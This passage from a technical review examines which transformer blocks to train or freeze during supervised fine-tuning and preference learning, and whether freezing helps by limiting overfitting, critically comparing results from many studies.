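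Part of the reason is that ROME worked almost everywhere. Its average success was above 96% at every tested block except the last, so there was little variation for location to explain. But this is also evidence against the assumption, because it means a fact can be overwritten in many places where it does not appear to be stored. The residual stream makes this possible, since one block can add a correction to another's output.

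Location predicted editing success somewhat better when Hase and colleagues changed the editing task to match how they had located the fact, so that the edit had to restore the right answer despite the noise. Even then, always editing an early or middle block worked better than editing the block where the fact was located.

These results come from replacing one fact by changing one matrix, which is much narrower than SFT on thousands of answers, so location may still be useful for choosing layers. It helped in the backdoor experiment by Liu and colleagues. They also found that block 12 of Llama 2-7B-Chat strongly influences the form of its answers. When they removed the main direction of variation there, 87% of the answers kept their meaning, but 62% changed in template phrases such as "Sure! Here is the response". This shows where a trained chat model controls part of its style, but a pretrained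 model might learn the same style equally well in other blocks.

Freezing the block that performs a function does not fully protect the function, because training other blocks can still change its input and how later blocks use its output. Locating an ability can suggest which layers to freeze, but a training run is needed to check whether freezing them preserves the ability.

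## Which depth to train and how much to freeze

Several research groups have trained only the early, middle or late blocks of a model, and their results conflict. In one set of experiments, training a middle segment gave the best mathematics scores. In another, training only the first block gave much better conversation than training only the last. But studies of where fine-tuning changes a network suggest that the last blocks change most. Depth here runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output, so 0.6 in a 32-block model is at about block 19.

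### Why the last blocks change most

Zhao and colleagues compared the pretrained and SFT versions of the OLMo2 models, from 1B to 32B parameters. In the 32B model, the CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 until about block 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last block. When they fine-tuned the 13B model themselves, the change in the attention weights grew from about 0.05 in the early blocks to more than 0.10 in the last. This measurement excluded the feed-forward matrices, which hold most of a block's weights. They suggest that the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens as it passes back through the network. If so, the pattern would reflect where the blocks are more than how useful their changes are.

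In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) tested this explanation with 240 training runs on 15 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Billa compared each model's activations before and after training at seven depths and fitted a line to the amount of change by depth. The slope was positive, meaning more change towards the output, in 189 of 190 ordinary runs. Billa froze the lower half of the network in 38 of those runs, which all but guarantees a positive slope, but the slope was also positive in 151 of the other 152.

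Billa then repeated some of the runs with equal steps. After each optimiser step, the program rescaled the update to every block $l$ so that

$$\frac{\|\Delta W_l\|}{\|W_l\|}=0.001$$

while keeping its direction. If larger steps in the late blocks were the whole explanation, the slopes would have dropped to about zero. The table gives the slopes for next-token prediction, the objective closest to SFT. In a sequential block, the design that Llama uses, the feed-forward network reads the stream after attention has added to it. In a parallel block, both read the same input.

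| Model | Block design | Slope, ordinary steps | Slope, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.18–0.22 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.13–0.17 | 0.265 |

Step size therefore explains the whole slope in one small model, part of it in two others and none of it in the remaining three. Billa concludes that the pattern has several causes, whose shares vary with model design, size and training objective. But change can also build up with depth even when every block's weights move equally, because the activations after block 10, for example, carry the changes made by blocks 1 to 9 as well. This mechanical effect may explain part of any slope that remains in the equal-step test. The runs also used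 Wikipedia text, with no instruction tuning.

Even a change that has nothing to do with position can be large but do little to reduce the loss. AdamW moves weights with small and large gradients about equally far, so two weights with steady gradients of 0.01 and 1 might both move by 0.001. The first move would lower the loss by about 0.00001 and the second by about 0.001, a hundred times as much.

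In Billa's placement experiment, the size of a layer's change helped little in choosing which layers to train. The experiment compared LoRA additions in the layers that had changed most with additions in randomly chosen layers, using the same number of trainable parameters. On BERT's pretraining task, the final loss was 2.440 with the most-changed layers, 2.305 with random layers and 2.257 with smaller additions in every layer. On Mamba, which has a different design and changes more concentrated at the output, the most-changed layers did marginally better than random ones (1.178 against 1.180), but smaller additions in every layer were again best (1.148).

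Harada and colleagues trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters, by far the most SFT runs that bear on this question. The correlation between the size of the weight change and the improvement in test scores peaked at a relative depth of about 0.6, well below the blocks that changed most. The changes in different base models were also most similar at that depth.

This correlation is a reason to try training only the middle blocks, but weak evidence that doing so will work. It comes from comparing whole training runs. A dataset that suits a model may raise its scores and also change its middle blocks. In that case, freezing the other blocks would bring no benefit. Harada and colleagues suggest training only the middle layers but did not test it.

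### Training only a middle segment

Zhao and colleagues did test it by dividing each OLMo2 model into five equal segments and putting LoRA adapters in some of them, keeping the number of trainable parameters roughly constant. The table shows the share of GSM8K problems that the models solved.

| Model | LoRA in all blocks | Best choice of segments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 0.28 | Second fifth | 0.375 |
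| OLMo2-13B | 0.27 | Second to fourth fifths | 0.30 |
| OLMo2-32B | 0.29 | Second and third fifths | 0.32 |

Training only the first or last fifth of the blocks did worse than training every block. With only the first fifth trained, the 13B model scored 0.22 and the 32B model scored 0.25. The 1B model scored 0.135 with only the last fifth trained, compared with 0.19 with all blocks trained.

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. If two models disagree on 30% of them, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about 1.5 points, so luck in the choice of problems cannot explain the 9.5-point gain at 7B. The 3-point gains are about two standard errors. But the best segments differ from model to model, and Zhao and colleagues apparently picked them by these same scores. There are 30 ways to train some but not all of five segments, and the best of many noisy results tends to overstate the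 true gain. They report no repeated runs that would show by how much.

LoRA in all blocks scored only 0.01 higher at 32B than at 7B, and the best 32B result is lower than the best 7B result. Larger models of the same family normally solve more of these problems, so something other than mathematical ability, such as the answer format or the learning rate, may have lowered the scores. Training the second fifth of the 7B model may have avoided that problem without improving its reasoning.

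Zhao and colleagues call the best-performing segment of the 7B model "upper-middle", but in their notation it is the second fifth from the input, at depths of 0.2 to 0.4. Harada and colleagues found the highest correlation at a depth of 0.6, which is outside that range. Both results favour "the middle", but they imply training different blocks.

A finer test on the 13B model raises the same difficulty. Zhao and colleagues trained one tenth of the network at a time and measured accuracy on ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements. Accuracy rose from 0.450 with the first tenth to 0.477 with the fifth, then fell to 0.382 with the last. Training the seventh tenth gave no better accuracy than training the first, and training the eighth gave only 0.422, so the good region in this test ended at a depth of about 0.6, although the paper describes depths of 0.2 to 0.8 as a broad, stable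 region. Models tested on ToxiGen usually have to label each statement as hateful or harmless. If that was the task here, guessing would score about 0.5, and all ten runs scored below that. These differences in accuracy may then only show how training each part shifts the model's preference for one label.

Zhao and colleagues also swapped segments between the pretrained and SFT versions of each model, without further training. On the 13B model, swapping the first or last fifth lowered MMLU by 0.001 or 0.002, and swapping middle blocks raised it by 0.003. On the full test, 0.003 is 42 questions out of 14,042. That is about one standard error if the models disagree on 10% of the questions, and two and a half if they disagree on 2%. On a sample of 1,000 questions, the size used in some of their other analyses, it would be three questions. They acknowledge that the effects are small, and they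 rely on the trend being similar across models and datasets. Even so, swaps that hardly affect the score cannot show which blocks matter, because SFT may have changed little of what MMLU tests.

Perplexity on the text of two instruction benchmarks, IFEval and MT-Bench, served as the measure of forgetting. On IFEval, the pretrained 13B model had a perplexity of 14.53. Training only the third and fourth fifths of the blocks raised it to 14.54, the first fifth to 14.61, the last fifth to 14.65, and all blocks to 14.70. The order was the same on MT-Bench. Training the third and fourth fifths changed perplexity least, even though it involved twice as many blocks as training the first or last fifth, so the small change is not simply due to training fewer blocks.

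Still, the largest rise on either benchmark is only about 1.3%, and instruction prompts are a narrow sample of what a model learns in pretraining. A model that learned nothing from fine-tuning would score perfectly on this measure, so it needs to be read together with a score for the new task. At 13B, a different combination, the second to fourth fifths, scored best on GSM8K. These figures are consistent with less forgetting from middle blocks, but they cannot show that the setting that learned mathematics best also forgot least.

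### Preference learning at different depths

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) usually follows SFT. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, $y_w$ being the one that people or a model judge preferred and $y_l$ the other, and minimises

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalises moving away from that copy. This objective differs from the SFT objective, so the results are only indirect evidence about SFT.

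In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) applied DPO to only the first or last few blocks of two SFT models. The table gives the length-corrected percentage of AlpacaEval 2.0 requests on which a model judge preferred the trained model's answer.

| Blocks trained | Llama 3.2-3B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.83 | 3.06 |
| Last one | 3.52 | 4.03 |
| Last three | 1.85 | 4.05 |
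| First one | 9.49 | 14.94 |
| First three | 9.24 | 16.38 |
| All | 11.44 | 20.16 |

At 8B, training only the first block gave 69% of the improvement from training every block. The first and last blocks have the same number of weights, so parameter count cannot explain the difference in their results. One likely reason is that every later block can use a change in the first block, including when it gathers information from earlier tokens. A change in the last block affects only the choice of the next token at each position.

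The learning rate may also explain part of the gap. Zhu and colleagues used 0.000005 for all the partial runs, ten times the rate that worked best for full DPO at 8B. Training only the last block lowered the MT-Bench grade to 5.67. The starting model had scored 6.99 on the first turn and 6.43 on the second. If the block had merely learned too little, the grade would have stayed about the same, so the rate may have been too high for that block.

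Further experiments by the same group, in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), show how much the learning rate matters. They inserted an extra block before the first block of Qwen2.5-7B, initialized it to leave the model's output unchanged, and trained only that block. With $\beta=0.01$, raising the learning rate from 0.0000005 to 0.000005 increased the single block's win rate from 17.53 to 20.66 but lowered that of full DPO from 25.20 to 12.05. Training the single block therefore looks much worse than full training at the lower rate but much better at the higher one. With $\beta=0.005$, the higher rate hurt the single block too, lowering its win rate from 25.74 to 19.94.

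Neither paper tested a middle block. *Hierarchical Alignment* (Chen, Dong and Zhang, 2025) did, using DPO on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. The study trained LoRA additions to the attention matrices in eight overlapping windows, one window at a time, with three random seeds each. Each window covered about a third of the blocks. DPO loss starts at $\log 2$, or 0.6931, because the trained model and the frozen copy start out identical. On Qwen, training the first nine blocks lowered the loss only to 0.6919, while training the best window, at depths of 0.46 to 0.79, lowered it to 0.6753. On Llama, the best window was at depths of 0.19 to 0.53 and reached 0.6559, while the two deepest windows stayed above 0.681.

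Chen and colleagues also compared setups with exactly the same number of trainable parameters. On Qwen, they tested rank-16 additions in the nine middle blocks against rank-5 or rank-6 additions in all 28 blocks, with 3.244 million parameters in each setup. Concentrating the additions in the middle lowered the loss by 0.0086 on Qwen and 0.0057 on Llama, relative to spreading them across all blocks. Both 95% intervals exclude zero, though the one for Llama only just does.

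The lower loss did not reliably mean better answers. On Llama, both model judges preferred the answers from the additions spread over all blocks. On Qwen, one judge preferred the answers from the additions in the middle blocks, and two found no clear difference. Chen and colleagues then compared their chosen window with rank-16 additions in every block, which have about three times as many parameters. The difference in loss was too small to resolve on either model. On Llama, the judges preferred the all-block version by 6.1 and 7.7 points. Human annotators leaned the same way on both models, but the intervals for their preferences include zero.

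*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) also places preference effects in the middle layers, but its evidence is much weaker. Chaudhury used activation patching, which copies one block's activations from a tuned model into its base model and measures how much more the base model then favours the preferred answer. The effect was largest at block 8 of 16 in Llama 3.2-1B. The study covers only one pair of models and 80 pairs of answers, and it describes the tuned model both as preference-tuned and as supervised fine-tuned. A regression meant to confirm the result singled out the same block, but with a negative coefficient, so larger activation differences there went with smaller effects. Because the activations at block 8 also carry changes from all the blocks below it, copying them can show that the difference matters by that depth, but not that training block 8 produced it.

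### What could explain the disagreement

A difference in objective does not fully explain the disagreement, because the DPO results also conflict with each other, even on the same model. Training the first block of Llama 3.1-8B worked well for Zhu and colleagues. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the window starting at that block was not in the low-loss group, but the window starting three blocks later was.

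A more likely explanation for the different first-block results is that the two studies trained different weights. Zhu and colleagues trained every weight in a block, including the feed-forward matrices. Chen and colleagues trained only small additions to the attention matrices, with far fewer parameters in total. Training the first block may work well only when its feed-forward network can change. Training the first block of one model in both ways would test this.

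Parameter count explains little of the effect of depth, which remains when the counts match. Parameter count matters more in comparisons between training a few blocks and training the whole network. Concentrating a fixed number of parameters in the middle blocks lowered DPO loss, but that advantage disappeared when every block got additions of the same rank.

The learning rate could account for many of the reported gains. At a fixed rate, training fewer blocks usually moves the model less per step. If each block's update moves the output by a similar amount, training 6 of 30 blocks moves it about a fifth as far. When the learning rate is too high for the all-block run, a partial run then looks better because it moves the model less, regardless of which depth it trains. Raising the rank of the remaining low-rank additions offsets some of this reduction. Zhao and colleagues do not report a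 learning-rate search for their segment runs, so the learning rate could explain their largest gain.

The best window of layers to train also depends on the model family. Chen and colleagues used the same data and training settings for Qwen and Llama, but the best windows for the two barely overlap. Ranking layers does not settle which to train, since layer-selective LoRA often picks early and final blocks, while the middle-segment results suggest that training those blocks alone is a poor choice.

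The studies agree that training only the last blocks tends to give poor results. This holds for the mathematics runs on OLMo2, both preference-learning comparisons and the ToxiGen test. Someone who chose which blocks to train by how much their weights change would pick these same blocks.

### How much to freeze

The number of blocks that need training depends on the task. Billa trained progressively larger groups of layers at the output end, trying four or five sizes per model, and looked for the smallest group whose loss came within 5% of full fine-tuning. Mamba needed 2 of its 24 layers for next-token prediction, and BERT needed 6 of its 12 for its own pretraining task. Both needed every layer for an objective that teaches a model to compare sentences. Training too few blocks also hurt in the Chinese-instruction experiment described earlier, where training 12 of 36 left perplexity about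 twice as high as training them all.

Freezing a quarter of the network is a much milder restriction. In Shi and colleagues' LoRA runs on Llama 2-7B, it reduced performance only slightly, even when the frozen matrices were the first or last quarter of the network, which is roughly eight whole blocks.

Freezing more of a model does not guarantee better retention either. When Zhu and colleagues froze all the original blocks of Qwen2.5-7B and trained only the inserted block, the model's GSM8K score fell from 82.2% to 72.7%. The same method raised the score of Llama 3.1-8B from 57.0% to 60.7%.

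The computing time saved depends on the depth of the trained blocks as well as their number. The backward pass can stop at the lowest trained block, so training the last third of the network avoids most of the pass, and training the middle third avoids about a third. Training the first block requires a backward pass through the whole network, though the program still skips the weight gradients and optimiser updates for the frozen blocks. On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO took 50 minutes when training only the inserted block, 110 with LoRA and 215 with full training.

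### Defaults and choices that need a trial

For SFT, the safest default is LoRA on all blocks and all matrix types, with a learning rate chosen by a short search. No study here gives reliable evidence that training fewer blocks improves conversation. Someone who wants to use modestly fewer training resources can freeze up to about a quarter of the matrices, spread through the network, and expect little loss in performance on models like those Shi and colleagues tested.

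If memory or time allows training only about a third of the blocks, the middle third is a reasonable place to start, with a higher LoRA rank to compensate for training fewer blocks. Training only the last blocks is a poor choice, even though it saves computation. Training only the first block is promising for preference learning, but none of these studies tested it for SFT.

Choosing the exact window of blocks to train requires a trial on the model in question, because the best window moved by up to a quarter of the network between Qwen and Llama. Freezing more than half of the blocks also requires a trial, as does applying a setting from DPO or mathematics to general conversation. A small trial could compare training the middle third of the blocks, an evenly spaced third and all blocks at three learning rates each, in nine short runs. The middle third and the evenly spaced third should have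 the same number of trainable parameters, and each option should be compared at its own best learning rate. Repeating the best run of each option with two more seeds shows how much the scores vary by chance. The comparison should use graded answers as well as loss, because the two gave opposite rankings on Llama. If the middle third does not beat the evenly spaced third by clearly more than the variation between seeds, there is little point in searching for a better window.

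## Whether freezing helps by limiting overfitting

A model overfits when it learns details of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones, such as one writer's mistakes or odd phrasings. Its loss on the training examples keeps falling while its loss on held-out examples, which it has not trained on, starts to rise. One explanation for the gains from freezing is that a model with fewer trainable weights learns fewer of these details and so gives better answers to new requests of the same kind. Because this explanation concerns the new task, a better MMLU score after training on conversation provides little evidence about it, since MMLU mostly measures what the model could already do.

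If freezing helps by limiting overfitting, freezing randomly chosen weights should help about as much as freezing selected ones, since the number of trainable weights is what matters. The benefit should shrink as the training set grows, because noise tends to cancel out across many examples. Freezing should also raise the training loss while lowering the held-out loss.

### Freezing as an unlimited penalty

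Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, fine-tuned image classifiers with a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights. They call it L2-SP, where SP stands for starting point, and argue that it controls overfitting by confining the search to the region around the starting weights. If each layer $l$ has its own penalty strength $\lambda_l$, training solves

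$$\min_\theta\;L_{new}(\theta)+\frac12\sum_l\lambda_l\,\|\theta_l-\theta_{0,l}\|^2$$

The weights of a layer with $\lambda_l=0$ can change freely, while those of a layer whose $\lambda_l$ grows without limit stay at their initial values. Partial freezing is therefore equivalent to setting $\lambda_l$ to zero for some layers and infinity for the rest, whereas L2-SP uses the same moderate value for every pretrained layer.

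Suppose the data alone would move a weight by $d$, and the loss has a curvature of 1. The penalty shortens the move to $d/(1+\lambda)$, so $\lambda = 1$ halves it and $\lambda = 99$ leaves 1% of it. Li and colleagues also tried penalising the absolute distance instead of its square. With $\lambda = 0.5$, that version shortens a move of 1 to 0.5 and cancels a move of 0.3, which the squared penalty would shorten to 0.2. It therefore freezes weights that the data alone would move only slightly. Another version does the same for whole groups of weights.

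They report that all these penalties did better than both ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and freezing the early layers. So even if limiting weight changes is useful, a moderate penalty on every layer may work better than freezing some of them. However, they also chose this kind of penalty because it preserves pretrained knowledge, so its success does not show that overfitting was the problem.

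### A bound on memorisation

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, offer a mathematical argument that training fewer weights makes a model depend less on any single example. Let $A(S)$ be the weights after training on a set $S$ of $n$ examples, and $A(S^i)$ the weights after training on the same set without example $z_i$. A model that memorises will do much better on $z_i$ when it has trained on it. If $p$ is the share of weights trained, their theorem limits the average difference in the loss $\ell$:

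$$\mathbb{E}\big|\ell(A(S^i),z_i)-\ell(A(S),z_i)\big|\le\frac{2\rho^2}{(\Lambda_{min}+2(1-p))\,n}$$

The theorem assumes that the loss changes by at most $\rho$ per unit of movement in the weights and that removing one example moves the trained weights only slightly. It also assumes that the loss does not curve downwards in any direction at the trained weights. $\Lambda_{min}$ is the smallest curvature at that point and is probably close to zero in a network with far more weights than examples. If $\Lambda_{min}$ is zero, the bound is $4\rho^2/n$ with a quarter of the weights frozen and $2\rho^2/n$ with half frozen.

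The bound does not really describe a frozen model, though. Fu and colleagues replace freezing with a penalty of strength 1 on the weights that would have been frozen, then average over random choices of those weights. Each weight is penalised in a share $1-p$ of the choices, so the average penalty is

$$(1-p)\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

This is L2-SP applied to every weight. In a partly frozen model, the trained weights have no penalty and can move as far as the data push them.

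The strength of 1 is also arbitrary. The derivation works equally well with a strength of 100, which would make the bound up to 100 times smaller without any change to the training. The theorem gives a reason to expect that pulling weights towards their starting values reduces memorisation, but it cannot show how much freezing a quarter of the weights would help.

A second theorem bounds the error on new examples by the training error plus a term that shrinks as fewer weights are trained. Fu and colleagues point out that the training error rises when too few weights are left to fit the data. They therefore expect that freezing more weights will at first lower the error on new examples and then raise it.

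### Two weights that share a correction

Freezing layers can leave a model farther from its starting point than training all of them would. Suppose the output is the sum of two weights, $a+b$, and must rise by 1. Gradient descent moves both weights by 0.5, so the model ends up $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}\approx0.71$ from its start. If $b$ is frozen, $a$ must move by 1, and the distance is also 1.

Freezing $b$ does not filter out noise either. If 0.2 of the required rise is due to an error in the training answer, both models learn the error completely. Freezing can stop a model from fitting an error only if the remaining weights cannot reproduce it. Freezing a quarter of Llama 2-7B's matrices leaves at least 3.9 billion trainable weights in the blocks, or 3.9 million for each of the 1,000 LIMA answers. The model very likely still has the capacity to memorise them.

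Freezing one weight does slow learning. With the squared error $\tfrac12(a+b-1)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes 20% of the remaining gap when both weights train, but only 10% when one does. After five steps, the output has risen by 0.67 with both weights training and by 0.41 with one, and the weights have moved distances of 0.48 and 0.41 from their start. At this stage the partly frozen model is closer to its start because it has learned less. A run that ends early may therefore overfit less with freezing, but a lower learning rate or fewer steps would have much the same effect.

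The pattern also appears in real models. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, trained randomly chosen individual weights and froze the rest. The fewer weights they trained, the further the model ended from its starting point, even though fewer weights were moving. They prove a related result for linear regression with more weights than examples. If the answers contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared distance that the trained weights travel is at least

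$$\sum_i\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda_i}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are proportional to the curvatures of the loss. Training fewer weights makes these curvatures smaller, so the distance grows. As long as the trained weights still outnumber the examples, such a model generally fits the noise exactly and has to travel further to do so.

Gradient descent can also take larger steps when the curvature is smaller. In the two-weight example, it is stable up to a learning rate of 1 when training both weights and up to 2 when training only one. For Llama 2-7B on SST-2, which tests whether a model can classify the sentiment of film reviews, Xu and Zhang found that the best learning rate was 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.05 when training 0.001% of the weights. Using the same rate for both would have put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

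### Random weights against selected weights

Xu and Zhang trained randomly chosen weights in only the query and value matrices of OPT, a family of models from 2022. They searched for the best learning rate for each method and gave each model 1,000 training examples per task, few enough that overfitting was a risk. The table gives average scores on 11 language tasks.

| Weights trained | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B |
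|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.36 | 70.16 | 75.82 |
| LoRA | 62.04 | 70.81 | 75.86 |
| Random 0.1% | 62.06 | 70.88 | 75.83 |
| Random 0.01% | 60.59 | 70.34 | 76.06 |
| Random 0.001% | 57.03 | 66.68 | 75.15 |

If overfitting were limiting full fine-tuning, training only a thousandth of the weights should have helped noticeably. The largest gain was 0.72 points, on OPT-1.3B, and the other two models hardly changed or did slightly worse. These results are better evidence that fine-tuning needs very few weights than that training fewer helps. When the trained weights were grouped in columns of each matrix instead of scattered, scores were lower and fell faster as the number of trained weights shrank, so the choice of weights matters even when their number is fixed.

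Fu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on seven small tasks, ten times each, comparing full fine-tuning with two methods that train only 0.5% of the weights. Full fine-tuning averaged 74.78, training randomly selected weights averaged 74.55, and their own method, which trains the weights with the largest gradients, averaged 77.12. Random selection thus scored 0.23 points below full fine-tuning, a gap less than half its standard error judging by the spread between runs, although they write that even random selection outperforms full fine-tuning. When they repeated the experiment with a different tenth of the training examples removed each time, random selection scored 74.83 and full fine-tuning 74.81. In the main experiment, their method beat random selection by 2.6 points, or about six standard errors. The number of trained weights cannot explain this lead because it was the same for both methods.

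In their random controls on Llama 2-7B, Shi and colleagues found that freezing a random quarter of the layers did not improve on LoRA, which suggests the same conclusion.

The overfitting explanation could still hold if a good selection freezes the weights that mostly fit noise. This is plausible for the method of Fu and colleagues, which sums gradients over several hundred steps before squaring them. It therefore tends to choose weights for training that many examples push in the same direction, which noise rarely does. It is less plausible for ILA, where a layer can score highly by helping the model memorise answers.

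### More training data

The three datasets that Shi and colleagues used differ greatly in size, which allows a rough test. The table shows the average gains from freezing across Llama 2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, using the grades in the paper's April 2025 revision.

| Dataset | Examples | MT-Bench, full fine-tuning | MT-Bench, LoRA | Vicuna, full fine-tuning | Vicuna, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
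| LIMA | 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| No Robots | 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 52,000 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The gains do not shrink steadily as datasets get larger in any column, and on the Vicuna prompts with full fine-tuning they grow. If the benefit fell in inverse proportion to the number of examples, as the stability bound does, a gain of 0.13 on LIMA would be about 0.003 on Alpaca-GPT4. But each MT-Bench average has a standard error of at least 0.1 under the assumptions used earlier, so these results cannot rule out a real decline. The datasets also differ in who wrote the answers and how long the models trained on them. Llama 2-7B with LoRA made 20 passes over LIMA, 3 over No Robots and 1.5 over Alpaca-GPT4.

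Full fine-tuning of Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca-GPT4 lasted only half a pass through the data, so the models saw no example twice. The loss on each new batch was effectively a held-out loss, because the model had not yet trained on those answers. Freezing still raised both models' MT-Bench grades by 0.13. If those gains are real, they cannot come from less memorisation of repeated answers, although even a single pass can leave some noise from recent batches in the weights.

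The LoRA runs already used dropout and weight decay to limit overfitting. Dropout randomly switches off part of the added matrices' input at each training step. Weight decay in LoRA pulls the additions towards zero, and so pulls the model towards its starting point, which it doesn't do in full fine-tuning. Yet freezing improved MT-Bench grades slightly more in the LoRA runs than in the full fine-tuning runs. That is a little surprising if freezing is just another restraint of the same kind.

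Xu and Zhang provide a second test of dataset size, with the task held fixed. They repeated two tasks with the full training sets, which have 67,300 examples for SST-2 and 27,300 for MultiRC, a reading-comprehension test. The table shows how many points the random masks scored above or below full fine-tuning.

| Model and task | 0.1% trained, 1,000 examples | 0.1% trained, full set | 0.01% trained, 1,000 examples | 0.01% trained, full set |
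|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, SST-2 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −2.0 | −1.3 |
| OPT-125M, MultiRC | −1.6 | +0.4 | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| OPT-1.3B, SST-2 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −1.1 | +0.3 |
| OPT-1.3B, MultiRC | +0.7 | −1.1 | +1.2 | −6.7 |

They conclude that full fine-tuning does comparatively better with more data, because fitting larger datasets requires training more weights. That is true of OPT-1.3B on MultiRC, but in the other three rows the masks improved relative to full fine-tuning. With 1,000 test questions, most of these differences are within about one or two standard errors. Only the 6.7-point deficit is clearly larger, and it comes from freezing 99.99% of the weights, so it has little bearing on freezing a quarter of them.

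### Penalties that vary by layer

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, put the per-layer penalty into practice for language models. They add to the ordinary loss

$$\eta\sum_l c_l\,\|\Delta W_l\|^2$$

where $\Delta W_l$ is the LoRA update in block $l$ and $\eta$ sets the overall strength. The factor $c_l$ is 1 in the lowest third of the network, falls through the middle third and stays at a small minimum in the top third. The fall follows a cubic curve, so seven eighths of it is over halfway through the middle third. They restrain the lower blocks most because their own tests, similar to those that Hase and colleagues ran on GPT-J, located most of the pretrained knowledge there.

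They trained Llama 2-7B on MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 worked mathematical problems. MATH is a harder test, drawn from competition problems.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 60.58 | 16.88 |
| L2-LoRA | 65.32 | 18.12 |
| Full fine-tuning | 66.50 | 19.80 |

A penalty on the updates improved LoRA's GSM8K score by 4.7 points, about three standard errors if one model is right and the other wrong on 30% of the problems. The average on eight commonsense tests rose from 77.6 to 79.9, but Zhang and colleagues took the scores for LoRA without the penalty from another paper, whose training may have differed in ways other than the penalty.

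Reduced overfitting probably doesn't explain the gain in mathematics, because full fine-tuning has the most freedom to overfit and it scored highest on both tests. Zhang and colleagues credit the gain to knowledge preserved in the lower blocks. In a separate run, training the original LLaMA-7B on common-sense tasks lowered its MMLU score from 29.8% to 28.3% with L2-LoRA and to 23.1% with LoRA. Zhang and colleagues don't report a run with the same penalty in every block, which would show whether the gain depends on restraining the lower blocks in particular.

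Restraining some blocks also led others to change more, as in the two-weight example. L2-LoRA changed the lower blocks less than plain LoRA did and the upper blocks more. The plotted changes reach about 8 for L2-LoRA and about 1 for LoRA, so L2-LoRA may have moved the model as a whole further from its starting weights.

### Dropping updates at random

The set of frozen weights can also change at every step, much like dropout. In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) discarded a random half of the gradient entries at each step of SFT on reasoning problems, choosing a new half each time, so no weight stayed frozen for long. The average score on six reasoning tests ended 0.7 points lower than with ordinary SFT, whereas a higher score would be expected if random freezing had limited overfitting in these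 runs. The same method lowered the score by 4.23 points in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones.

They also undid random parts of the finished SFT update. Undoing 10% raised the average score across six tests from 29.3 to 29.6, and undoing 50% lowered it to 28.4. They take the small rise as a sign of overfitting. However, two of the tests are American Invitational Mathematics Examinations from different years, with 30 problems each. One more correct answer on either would raise the average by 0.56 points, so a rise of 0.3 is too small to show anything. It is better supported that many of the weight changes made by SFT are unnecessary for its test scores, which explains why freezing can be harmless but not why it would help.

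Yuan and colleagues then froze weights during SFT, but they chose the ones that earlier reinforcement learning had changed most, to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned at that stage.

### The missing loss curves

The most direct evidence that freezing helps by limiting overfitting would be a higher training loss and a lower held-out loss when layers are frozen. None of the studies discussed here reports both losses for SFT on conversation with and without a quarter of the network frozen, and Shi and colleagues report neither loss.

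Fu and colleagues come closest to testing this, using classification tasks. They varied the share of trained weights from 2% down to 0.02%. Below a certain share, scores on both the training and the test examples fell sharply, which is underfitting. They write that above that share, average scores in most tasks also fell as they trained fewer weights, yet they describe this as better generalisation, so it is unclear whether they observed the improvement their theory predicts.

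The training lengths that Shi and colleagues selected provide mixed, indirect evidence. They give settings for six full fine-tuning baselines, and for five of them they selected the shortest length they tried. This suggests that longer training hurt, through either overfitting or damage to old abilities, and that an even shorter baseline might have matched the partly frozen model. For Llama 2-7B trained on LIMA with LoRA, however, they selected 20 passes, the longest length they tried. If overfitting had been lowering the scores they used to choose the length, a shorter run should have scored higher. Freezing still raised the MT-Bench grade by 0.27 in that setting, the second-largest gain in the revision.

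The missing test, which would take little extra work, is to hold out a tenth of the examples, train with and without freezing at several learning rates, and record training and held-out loss throughout. If the partly frozen run has the lower held-out loss even when each run stops at its best point, that would be good evidence for the overfitting explanation, especially if its training loss were higher. If both runs reach the same lowest held-out loss and the partly frozen one only gets there later, freezing is just slowing the training down. Freezing might still improve graded answers without lowering held-out loss, since loss and judged quality disagreed in the DPO experiments on Llama. If that happened, the cause would have to be something other than overfitting.

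## Whether freezing helps by preventing forgetting

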